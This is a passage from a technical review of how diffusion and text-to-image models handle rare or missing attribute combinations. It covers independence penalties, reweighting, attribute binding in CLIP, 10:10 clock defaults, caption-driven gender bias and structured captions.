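*Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025), a companion paper, used the same portraits but left out blond women. The penalty raised the success rate from 41% to 85%, compared with 97% for an ordinary model trained on all combinations. Hair covers far more of a portrait than a smile, and Gaudi and colleagues suggest that smiles are hard to control because they take up so little space. This would fit Park and colleagues' idea of concept signal. But the two experiments also used different image sizes, and only the smile experiment ran diffusion on compressed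 images.

The generated images of blond women were good enough to train a hair-colour classifier. Its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 80.7%, compared with 55.8% for a classifier trained on the ordinary model's images. Overall accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.1%, which the paper attributes to a trade-off between independence and fidelity.

Gaudi and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model, on portraits without smiling men. The penalty raised the success rate from 14% to 49% when they combined the prompts "smiling celebrity" and "male celebrity". It made little difference with a single prompt for a smiling man (57% and 59%). The original model had surely learned from many photographs of smiling men, so this experiment does not test an unseen combination.

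CoInD needs a fixed list of attributes and a label for each attribute on the training images, neither of which ordinary captions provide. It also has to be retrained whenever the list grows.

### Giving rare combinations more weight

Instead of adding a penalty, one can make rare combinations count more in training. Sakurai and Yamanishi use the weight introduced earlier, w = P(label) / P(label | attribute). Their method DR-Diff, from November 2026, applies this weight to a model that is already trained, which saves training a new one. If ε_base is the trained model's prediction, a copy of the model learns to predict the corrected target

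ε̃ = ε_base + η w (ε − ε_base),

where ε is the actual noise and η is a step size. The bracket is the old model's error. For common pairs, the target corrects only part of this error, and for rare pairs it overcorrects.

A short calculation shows how far one can go. Let ε\* be the best possible prediction, which is the average of ε given everything the network receives. A copy that fits its targets perfectly has the remaining error

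(1 − ηw)(ε\* − ε_base).

This is smaller than the old error when ηw is between 0 and 2. Sakurai and Yamanishi set η = 1, so they capped the weights at 1.9.

In the formula, a weight of 1, as in ordinary training, removes the error completely, while a weight of 1.9 leaves 90% of it with the opposite sign. A network that could fit every condition perfectly would not benefit from the weights, because the right answer for a blue triangle doesn't depend on how common blue triangles are. Weights can help only when the network or the data are too limited to get every condition right, so training has to trade accuracy on some conditions for accuracy on others. The cap also limits their effect, since the rare blue triangle that should count 50 times in the earlier example would count only 1.9 times here.

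The main tests used artificial points instead of images. In the cluster data, a class and one continuous attribute determine a point's position in the plane. In the Swiss-roll data, a class and two attributes determine its position on a rolled-up sheet in ten dimensions. In both datasets, the class depends strongly on the attributes. Sakurai and Yamanishi generated samples for combinations that were extremely rare in training and compared them with the true distribution.

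| Method | Clusters | Swiss roll |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary model** | 0.734 | 4.785 |
| **With classifier-free guidance** | 1.555 | 4.080 |
| **Weighted training from scratch** | 0.698 | 3.770 |
| **DR-Diff** | 0.719 | 3.661 |

*Median sliced Wasserstein distance from the true distribution (lower is better), over five datasets with five training runs each.*

Guidance doubled the error on the clusters but reduced it on the Swiss roll. Sakurai and Yamanishi attribute the cluster result to a pull towards dense regions of the training data, and so towards the spurious correlation. That pull evidently did not prevent an improvement on the Swiss roll, so the two results don't establish whether guidance generally makes a shortcut worse.

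DR-Diff hardly changed the error on the clusters. On the Swiss roll, 40 further passes through the data with DR-Diff matched 200 passes of weighted training from scratch. Extra training alone might explain part of this gain, so a control experiment replaced the estimated weights with random numbers between 0 and 1.9. The median error fell by only 0.35, from 4.570 to 4.225, compared with 1.12 with the estimated weights. These weights therefore account for most of the improvement.

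Although the theory requires every combination to have a positive probability, the paper describes one of the cluster test points as lying in a region of zero density. The formula that generates the clusters never gives a probability of exactly zero, but at the far end of the attribute's range, the rarest class has a probability of about six in a million. Each dataset had only 5,000 examples, so there would almost certainly be no example nearby to reweight. This may be why none of the weighting methods helped much on the clusters.

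Sakurai and Yamanishi also used DR-Diff to generate extra training data for classifiers. In a classifier that predicts who passes the bar exam, the extra data reduced the difference in false positive rates between white and non-white candidates from 51 to 44 percentage points. They ran the experiment once and did not test data from an unweighted generator, so it is unclear whether the weights contributed to the reduction.

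### New combinations without a request

Gaudi and colleagues conclude that diffusion models lack a bias towards composition and reproduce the dependencies in their training data. An earlier experiment by Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), reported in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, complicates this conclusion. They trained diffusion models on images with perfectly correlated features. In one dataset, the objects came in three kinds, each with its own shape, colour, size range and orientation range. The models received no condition and only had to generate images like those in the training data.

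At some stages of training, the models drew objects with a new combination of shape and colour, although a perfect model would never mix the three kinds of object. A model trained on portraits in which age and gender were perfectly correlated also produced combinations of the two that were missing from the data.

Scimeca and colleagues distinguish three stages of training. At first, most generated images counted as new combinations but did not yet look like the training images. In a middle stage, which they call "originative", the images were realistic and some still showed new combinations. With further training, the model reproduced the data almost perfectly and new combinations became rare.

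The first stage is weak evidence of recombination because the pictures are malformed, and a classifier that guessed at random on them would report a new combination 96% of the time. Four features with three values each allow 81 combinations, and only three occurred in training. The middle stage is more informative. Its mixtures must come from the network's own biases, since nothing in the training images shows that shape and colour can vary separately.

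Park and colleagues saw the reverse order in their experiments, where longer training made new combinations appear. Their networks were given a condition that specified the new combination, so learning to follow it made them more accurate. Without a condition, a new combination is an error, and training gradually removes it. Whether more training helps or hurts recombination therefore depends on what the condition contains.

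Scimeca and colleagues used images from the middle stage to make classifiers rely on different features. They trained 100 classifiers at a time to agree on the real images but disagree on the generated ones. On the coloured objects, at most 11 of the 100 then relied mainly on something other than colour, and average accuracy in those cases fell from 100% to about 79%.

### When the dependence is real

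All these methods treat the correlation as a nuisance. Some correlations are facts about the world, and diffusion models can fail to learn those precisely enough. Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, drew simple scenes with a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. A coarse rule says that the sun and the shadow lie on opposite sides of the pole. A fine rule says that the sun, the top of the pole and the end of the shadow lie on a straight line, so that

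l₁h₂ = l₂h₁,

where l₁ is the sun's horizontal distance from the pole, l₂ the length of the shadow, h₁ the sun's height above the top of the pole and h₂ the height of the pole.

The model learned the coarse rule almost perfectly, with one violation in 2,000 images, but followed the fine rule only roughly. A straight line relating the two sides of the equation explained 85% of the variance, and only ten images came within 1% of satisfying the rule. In another task, with two touching circles whose sizes had a fixed ratio, a straight line explained 57% of the variance.

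Han and colleagues report in an appendix that they saw no clear improvement from training for up to ten times as long, using up to ten times as many images, doubling the resolution or using larger transformer networks. Using a classifier to steer the sampler towards images that obeyed the rule raised the 85% figure to 90%. The gain was limited because such classifiers were only 60% to 80% accurate at recognising violations.

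Two details make the result less dramatic. About 30% of the generated scenes lacked a recognisable sun, pole or shadow, so the model was inaccurate in general, not only about shadows. The paper also describes the sun as always twice as high as the pole. Under the rule, the shadow's length then equals the sun's horizontal distance from the pole, and the experiment does not test how a shadow changes with the sun's height alone.

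Han and colleagues also prove that a simple network trained with the usual diffusion loss retains an error on such rules. They divide an image into patches and require the sizes of the features in two patches to add up to one. Their network processes each patch separately, so it cannot use one patch to correct the other. This separation also lets a network recombine parts freely, and a less extreme form of it helped Bradley's networks draw more objects than they had seen together. Han and colleagues attribute the failure to the training objective, but much of it follows from the architecture. Their proof does not explain why networks that can compare distant parts of an image also missed the fine rule.

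Enforcing independence would make such errors worse. Suppose a dataset labels the sun as high or low and the shadow as short or long, with each value occurring half of the time, and a low sun always comes with a long shadow. At full noise, the true probability of a low sun with a long shadow is 50%, but CoInD's penalty pushes the network towards 25%, the probability under independence. If the penalty enforced independence fully, a user who asked only for a low sun would get a short shadow half of the time. On the digits, the same effect was desirable because it gave the 4s more varied colours.

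Gaudi and colleagues limit the method to attributes that do not cause one another, but the penalty cannot detect whether one attribute causes another. *Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) defines spuriousness in a generative model by the model's ability to compose attributes faithfully. By that definition, a model that could not draw a short shadow under a low sun would also have a spurious correlation.

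Reweighting is less dangerous here. If no training image shows a low sun with a short shadow, there is none to upweight, and all the existing images receive the same weight. For the same reason, reweighting cannot produce a blue triangle from data that contain none. CoInD can, but only because it assumes that the missing combination is possible. The labels alone don't show whether a missing combination is possible, like a blue triangle, or impossible, like a short shadow at sunset. Someone who knows the difference could apply the penalty only to the pairs of attributes that should vary freely, since CoInD computes it one pair at a time.

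## Evidence from large text-to-image systems

Large text-to-image systems are trained mostly on images and captions from the web, and nobody controls this data the way Gaudi and colleagues controlled their digits. There is also no list of which combinations are missing or which concepts the captions leave out. Researchers therefore infer the cause of an error by comparing the images that different prompts produce, and occasionally from counts in the few public training sets.

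### Prompts that contradict an association

When prompted with "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", a text-to-image model generated a night scene with a moon. Huberman and colleagues attribute such errors to a third concept that the prompt doesn't mention. In this case, the model associates howling wolves with the moon, which conflicts with midday. They call this a contextual contradiction because the requested concepts don't conflict with each other directly.

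They looked for these links in the network's attention, which shows how strongly each word of the prompt influences each part of the picture. The word "howling" influenced the moon as well as the wolf's mouth. For "a woman writing with a dart", "writing" influenced the area around the hand more strongly than "dart" did, and the woman still held a pen.

Huberman and colleagues addressed this by changing the prompt during denoising. A diffusion model fixes the layout and main colours in its first steps and adds details later, so later steps could not turn the wolf's dark scene into day. They began with "dog" and "bird" instead of "wolf" and "bat", which gave a daytime scene with one animal on the ground and one in the air. When they switched to the real prompt, the animals became a wolf and a bat. Starting with "rat" instead of "bird" failed. Rats don't fly, so the layout had nothing in the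 air, and the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings.

Huberman and colleagues used GPT-4o to choose the stand-ins and decide when to switch. They tested the method on two generators from 2024 with two sets of prompts. Whoops! contains 500 prompts that defy common sense, including 100 especially hard ones, and ContraBench contains 40 new prompts.

| Generator | Whoops! | Hard subset | ContraBench |
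|---|---|---|---|
| **FLUX.1 dev** | 78.9 | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| **FLUX.1 dev, changing prompts** | 85.1 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| **Stable Diffusion 3** | 82.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| **Stable Diffusion 3, changing prompts** | 85.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |

*How well the images match the prompts, from 20 (worst) to 100.*

The gain on the hard subset may be inflated. FLUX scored 11 points below Stable Diffusion 3 there but only 4 points below it on the full set, so the hard prompts may have been chosen partly because FLUX failed on them. Some of those failures would have been chance, and a second attempt would correct them without any new method. But the new method also raised FLUX's score by 9 points on ContraBench, whose prompts people selected only for containing a clear contradiction. GPT-4o graded the images, which could favour a method that GPT-4o steers. But 61 people who compared pairs of images judged the new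 method's image the better match in 81% of comparisons with plain FLUX.

FLUX could therefore draw many of these scenes even though the full prompt did not produce them. The method resembles the exaggerated prompts of Park and colleagues and has the same limitation, since someone must already know which request will work. Without worked examples in its instructions, GPT-4o chose worse stand-ins, and the score on the hard subset fell from 62.1 to 48.0. Bad stand-ins also caused 63% of the remaining failures. Another third involved things the generator could hardly draw, such as an empty swimming pool.

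Models can also associate the content of a picture with a style. FLUX normally produces realistic images, but it often drew a kangaroo delivering mail by bicycle as a cartoon, even when prompted for a photograph. A likely reason is that such scenes are more common in drawings than in photographs.

### Clocks at ten past ten

Watch advertisements usually show 10:10, and image generators do the same. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) measured this default on 52 models in October 2026. Each image had to contain three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images.

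Cazzaniga then asked 20 current models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Each prompt either gave the times in digits, described where each hand should point, or combined that description with a simple drawing of the three dials. Two AI models that were not given the requested times read the clocks and agreed on 96% of the dials.

| Request | All three correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
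| **No time** | – | 69% |
| **Time in digits** | 34% | 21% |
| **Hands described in words** | 30% | 18% |
| **Description and drawing** | 75% | 2% |

*Results for the 20 current models. The minute hand could be off by up to five minutes.*

These averages combine very different results from different models. With digits alone, GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst each drew the requested time correctly in all 27 images, including those from a repetition on a second platform. Other models released in the same period got none right.

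| Model | Clocks at 10:10 with no time requested | Correct images, digits | Correct images, drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT 2.5 Sunburst** | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| **Seedream 5 Pro** | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| **Nano Banana 2.1** | 22 of 27 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| **MAI Image 2.5** | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| **Flux.3** | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| **Ideogram 4.5** | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

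A model with a strong default can still follow the prompt. Seedream 5 Pro showed 10:10 almost every time when the prompt gave no time, but it drew the correct time whenever the prompt gave one in digits. Ideogram 4.5 seldom showed 10:10 by default, yet it failed every request. Its main problem seems to be converting a time into hand positions, which is a different fault from a shortcut. Across the 20 models, 25% of the clocks requested in digits showed 10:10, and another 23% showed an unrelated wrong time.

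In an earlier trial, some models printed the requested time on the dial, for example in the date window, but left the hands at 10:10, so they had read the time correctly but not used it to set the hands. The drawing helped most of them, but it also shows the correct hand angles, which are easier to copy than to work out from "2:35". Some models also copied the drawing's plain style, and a plain dial may be easier to draw correctly.

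Older models do much worse. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) tested four of them, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Flux.1. Fewer than 1% of the clocks these models generated had both hands within 6 degrees of the correct positions for the requested time. For the minute hand, 6 degrees is one minute, so this test is stricter than Cazzaniga's.

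Güzelant and colleagues then replaced the words with the angles themselves. A time of h hours and m minutes corresponds to

θ_hour = 360° · (h + m/60)/12, θ_minute = 360° · m/60,

so 2:35 means an hour hand at 77.5 degrees and a minute hand at 210. The condition gives the sine and cosine of each angle, which keeps 359 degrees close to 1 degree. After extra training with these conditions, Stable Diffusion 2.1 placed both hands correctly in 63% to 78% of images, depending on who read the clocks.

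The extra training images covered all twelve hours, so the model received both a better condition and the missing pictures, and a comparison with the original models cannot separate their effects. A related experiment with parts of round objects, such as three eighths of a pizza, comes closer to testing new cases. The retrained model was right for 85% of requests for fractions absent from its training, while ordinary models were right roughly 20% of the time on the whole task.

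Cazzaniga measured only clocks, but mentions another well-known default, wine glasses that never come out full. Lei and colleagues tested ten open models on 113 rare pairs of things and a common counterpart for each. The models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the common pairs and 0.80 and 0.90 on the rare ones. Rare pairs are still harder, but recent open models usually draw them.

Lei and colleagues also rewrote their prompts about altered laws of nature, replacing the names of key objects or attributes with descriptions. All ten models improved, which fits the idea that a familiar name evokes its usual associations. The gains were small, though, from 0.01 to 0.09, and may also have occurred because the descriptions made it clearer what to draw.

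### Which attribute belongs to which object

A model can fail to follow a prompt even when the prompt contradicts no association. Given "a brown boat and a blue cat", it may leave out the cat or swap the colours. For *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts to test for 27 kinds of error, and people judged whether each image followed its prompt. Three of the 27 are failures to attach a colour, shape or texture to the right object.

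| Model | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flux.1 dev** | 93% | 60% | 43% |
| **Stable Diffusion 3.5** | 97% | 50% | 63% |
| **Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium** | 93% | 30% | 53% |
| **Stable Diffusion 3 Medium** | 97% | 30% | 37% |
| **Stable Diffusion XL** | 40% | 3% | 23% |

*Share of images that people judged correct.*

By 2024, when the newer of these models appeared, open models did well on simple colour prompts but not on shape or texture prompts. Each category has about 30 prompts, so a score could easily be off by ten points, but the gap between colour and shape is much larger.

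This order reverses the one in Okawa and colleagues' small experiment, where the network learned colour last. One explanation is that real objects have characteristic shapes, so a triangular car departs much further from an ordinary car than a blue one does. The scores alone cannot confirm this, because the test has no matching prompts that ask for each object's usual shape. All five models also had success rates of only 0% to 7% on prompts that reverse a normal relation.

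Some of these errors may begin in the text encoder, because it is part of the mixing function M and processes the prompt before the image generator runs. Stable Diffusion models use CLIP's text encoder, which produces one vector for each word or part of a word.

In *TIE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026) study two errors in CLIP's word vectors: concept loss, where a requested object or attribute disappears, and concept confusion, where an attribute ends up on the wrong object. In prompts with two coloured objects, the second colour was more often missing or misplaced. CLIP processes text in one direction, so a word's vector can include information about earlier words but not later ones.

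To predict which concepts are at risk, Hong and colleagues measure how evenly a vector spreads over its d entries:

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j / log d, with p_j = |c_j| / Σ_k |c_k|.

H is 0 for a vector with a single nonzero entry and 1 for a vector whose entries all have the same size. Lost concepts tended to have higher H. Vectors with high H also tend to be closer to an average direction that all CLIP vectors share, and a vector near this direction contains less information specific to its own word.

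Hong and colleagues tested this by rotating the vectors without changing their length. Rotating them towards the shared direction raised the rate of lost concepts from 27.3% to 35.7%, and rotating them away lowered it to 22.3%. Rotating them equally far in random directions had almost no effect. The generator and the prompts stayed the same, so the change in the condition must have caused the difference.

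The evidence on confusion is less clear. In CLIP's first layer, a colour word usually has a stronger connection to its own object than to the other object. The strength of this connection distinguished correct pairs from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. But a colour word is normally right next to its object. When Hong and colleagues corrected for the distance between words, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.66, which means most of the signal came from word proximity.

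Simple distances between vectors in the encoder's final output do not show which colour belongs to which object, but this does not prove that the information is gone. "A brown boat and a blue cat" and "a blue boat and a brown cat" produce different lists of vectors, which may encode the pairing in a form that the generator uses badly. As with the codes for shape and colour, a condition can blend concepts and still be invertible.

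The repair that Hong and colleagues propose in fact adds some blending. For a colour vector c₁ and the vector c₂ of its object, it computes

c₁′ = (1 − α)c₁ + αc₂, c₂′ = (1 − α)c₂ + αc₁,

and it pushes the vectors of unrelated words apart. The formulas for the matching pair are a linear mixture, and one can undo it unless α is exactly ½. Here linear mixing evidently helps, because it marks which words belong together. Another step strengthens the vectors of concepts at risk of disappearing.

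| Model | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion XL** | 0.594 | 0.507 | 0.596 |
| **Stable Diffusion XL, changed vectors** | 0.700 | 0.563 | 0.670 |
| **Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large** | 0.777 | 0.612 | 0.752 |
| **Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, changed vectors** | 0.783 | 0.619 | 0.755 |

*Automatic scores for attaching attributes to objects, from 0 to 1.*

In the older model, changing only the condition improved all three kinds of binding. The newer model gained very little, perhaps because it also uses a second, larger text encoder. The method gets additional information from a grammar program, which matches each noun with its colour word. The improvement therefore shows that the generator benefits from clearer grouping, but not that CLIP had discarded the grouping.

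An earlier study, *Non-confusing Generation of Customized Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also attributed confusion between objects to their text vectors. It found that Stable Diffusion confused two objects more often when their vectors were close. The model rarely mixed up an octopus and a cat, but it often mixed up more similar pairs. But similar objects also look alike, so this correlation doesn't show whether the fault is in the text encoder or the image generator.

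### What counts in the training data reveal

If missing combinations cause these failures, success should depend on how often concepts occur together in training. The best evidence comes from tests of CLIP as a search tool, not from image generators. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected photographs whose objects all occurred in CLIP's training data, but never together, and tested how well CLIP matched these photographs with their captions.

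CLIP did about as well on the new combinations as on familiar ones when it searched for a photograph, and slightly worse when it searched for a caption. Its success depended on how common the separate objects were. Wiedemer and colleagues summarise this with the geometric mean of their frequencies, which for two objects is

f_avg = √(f₁ f₂).

If one object occurs a million times and another occurs 100 times, the geometric mean of their counts is 10,000. Making the rare object 100 times more common would raise the mean to 100,000, so collecting more pictures of rare objects helps even if those pictures never include the common one.

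The test may make new combinations look easier than they are, for two reasons. First, recognising one unusual object in a scene may be enough to find the right photograph. Second, the method counts a pair only when a training caption names both objects. A photograph of a dog on a sofa with the caption "our dog" does not count, so some combinations that the captions never mention may still have appeared in the training images.

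*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that combinations do matter. It measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

On artificial images of concept pairs, CLIP's accuracy rose almost linearly with this number (r = 0.97). Accuracy was 14% higher for the 5% of images with the highest values than for the 5% with the lowest. The two results are compatible because this test measures whether CLIP recognizes concepts in unfamiliar combinations, while a search only requires finding the best match in a collection.

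The counts are harder to interpret for generators. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that captions in a training set of Stable Diffusion contain "walking" over 3.45 million times, but "walking left" only 431 times and "walking right" 585 times. Most pictures of someone walking must show a direction, so the captions usually omit it. The model also had trouble drawing a black-and-white rainbow, but pictures of those are themselves scarce. Caption counts are low in both cases, although better captions would help only with the first.

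*CuRe* (2025) measured the correlation between how often cultural artefacts are named in Stable Diffusion 1.5's training captions and how people judged the generated images. The correlation was low for art and architecture. The paper suggests this may be because so many of these items hardly occur in the captions, which leaves little variation to explain.

### When captions leave out gender

The gap between pictures and captions can also make a model look more biased than its data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with the training pictures whose captions named the same occupation. They measured amplification as

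A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women among the generated images and T the percentage among the training images. About 25% of the engineers in the training images were women, but only 10% of those that the model drew. This gives A = 40 − 25 = 15, so the model seems to have made the imbalance much worse.

The prompts did not mention gender, however, while almost 60% of the training captions did. People mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. For example, captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. If 20 of 100 mechanics in the data were women, about 6 women and 56 men would have captions without a gender word. A model that reproduced this data perfectly would draw women only about 10% of the time for the prompt "mechanic", although women make up 20% of the mechanics in the data.

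This is the earlier "triangle" calculation in a real setting. For engineers, the training pictures without gender words in their captions also showed 10% women, so by this comparison the model had not amplified the gender imbalance. Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for all the occupations, using training captions that were more and more like the prompts.

| Training captions used for comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
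|---|---|---|
| **All that name the occupation** | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| **Without gender words** | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| **Most similar to the prompts** | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| **Both restrictions** | 4.35 | 3.59 |

*Average amplification in percentage points.*

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared, and amplification was minimal when Seshadri and colleagues used real training captions as prompts. Even with both restrictions, some remained for certain wordings, such as 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of" someone in the occupation. The researchers also left out occupations whose imbalance reversed between the training and generated images.

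The pictures are still unbalanced, but more complete captions could reduce the imbalance without any new pictures.

Newer models also have strong defaults, but not always the same ones. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 with prompts such as "a person" and "someone". The Gemini model mostly drew people who looked female, while the GPT model mostly drew people who looked male. Since both models received the same prompts, the difference must come partly from the companies' different choices in data or training.

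Naming an attribute in the prompt does not always stop a model from drawing the stereotype. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IMPLICIT-Bench* with sets of three prompts for the same scene. One prompt leaves an attribute open, one asks for the stereotype and one asks for its opposite. For instance, Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and still drew a man in every sample when the prompt asked for a woman.

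They made three images for each neutral prompt and grouped the scenes by how many of these showed the stereotype.

| Neutral images showing the stereotype | Success when asked for the stereotype | Success when asked for the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | about 38% | about 38% |
| **One or two** | 81% | about 53% |
| **All three** | 97% | 54% |

*Results for Qwen-Image, on scenes chosen because the model tended towards the stereotype.*

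The gap widens as the default gets stronger because requests for the stereotype succeed more often, while requests for the opposite do not become less successful. Scenes in which no neutral image showed the stereotype may often involve attributes that are hard to depict, such as nationality, which would lower both success rates.

The kind of failure gives clearer evidence of an association. Among images whose prompts asked for the opposite of the stereotype, 2.8% showed the stereotype when the model had no default, compared with 31% when the default was strongest. These prompts name the attribute, so a word missing from the prompt cannot explain the error. Incomplete training captions still could, since a model trained on many images of movers captioned without the word "man" may have learned to infer gender from the job.

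Dai and colleagues gave the closed models GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 only the neutral prompts, so they did not measure how often these models follow a prompt that asks for the opposite of a stereotype. GPT Image 2 followed the neutral prompts in 99.6% of its images but also had the highest average stereotype score of the four models tested, which shows that a model can follow a prompt almost perfectly and still use stereotypes to fill in details the prompt leaves open.

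### Changing the captions

The most direct way to test how captions affect a model is to keep the pictures and rewrite the captions. OpenAI did this in 2023 while developing the image generator DALL-E 3. Its researchers trained similar models on original web captions, short machine-written captions and detailed machine-written captions. Both kinds of machine-written caption made the generated images match their prompts better. The improvement was small when the test prompts were ordinary captions and much larger when they were detailed machine-written ones. OpenAI then trained DALL-E 3 on a mix of captions that was 95% machine-written.

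Part of this gain may have the same source as the effect Seshadri and colleagues found, since the models did best on prompts that resembled their training captions. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well images matched prompts, but CLIP is unreliable at telling which colour belongs to which object, and an overall score does not separate unusual combinations from common ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that captions matter, but it does not show that better captions remove shortcuts. DALL-E 3 also differed from its predecessor in other ways, so its success as a product does not show how much the captions helped.

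Detailed machine-written captions have since become common, as Hayes and colleagues note, but making them even longer may not help. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) trained a single Qwen-Image network on captions of many lengths, then used it to recreate a picture that was not in the training data. The network received four descriptions of the same objects and relationships, from short to long, with the same random starting noise each time. The longer descriptions brought the result hardly any closer to the original. The comparison is well controlled, but it uses only one picture, and the paper cautions against drawing general conclusions from it.

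The paper proposes structured captions instead, in which every visual property has its own named field. The company Bria had already built a generator on this idea. *Generating an Image From 1,000 Words* (2025) presents FIBO, the first open model trained entirely on long structured captions. Every training caption covers the same set of detailed attributes. A vision-language model expands a user's short prompt into the same format, and the user can then edit a single field, such as a colour, and generate the picture again.

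Captioning images with a fixed set of fields addresses reporting bias, because a colour field must be filled in even when the colour is the usual one. In the masking experiment's terms, this would bring α close to zero for every object. It would work only if the captioning model's answers depend on the image, because a model that has learned to associate strawberries with red could fill in "red" whatever the picture shows. Complete captions also would not add pictures of yellow strawberries to the training data.

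According to *Generating an Image From 1,000 Words*, FIBO followed prompts more closely than any other open model at the time. The paper also introduces a test in which one model describes a real photograph and the generator rebuilds it from the description. This measures how much a caption can convey, but real photographs mostly show ordinary combinations of concepts, so a model could score well and still draw a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one.

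The comparison with other open models also changes several things at once. FIBO has its own training images and a new way of feeding text into the network, and its expanded prompt contains far more detail than the user typed. The expansion alone could fix some errors by specifying that the strawberry is yellow all over, much as GPT-4o's rewritten prompts helped FLUX without retraining.

Other developers use several kinds of caption side by side. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes general captions, captions for pictures full of text, structured captions for diagrams, and "knowledge captions", which add background information that need not be visible in the picture. This information may teach the model useful facts, but the text then no longer depends only on what the picture shows. For example, a caption that adds "strawberries turn red as they ripen" to a picture of a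 pale, unripe strawberry would pair the word "red" with a fruit that isn't red.
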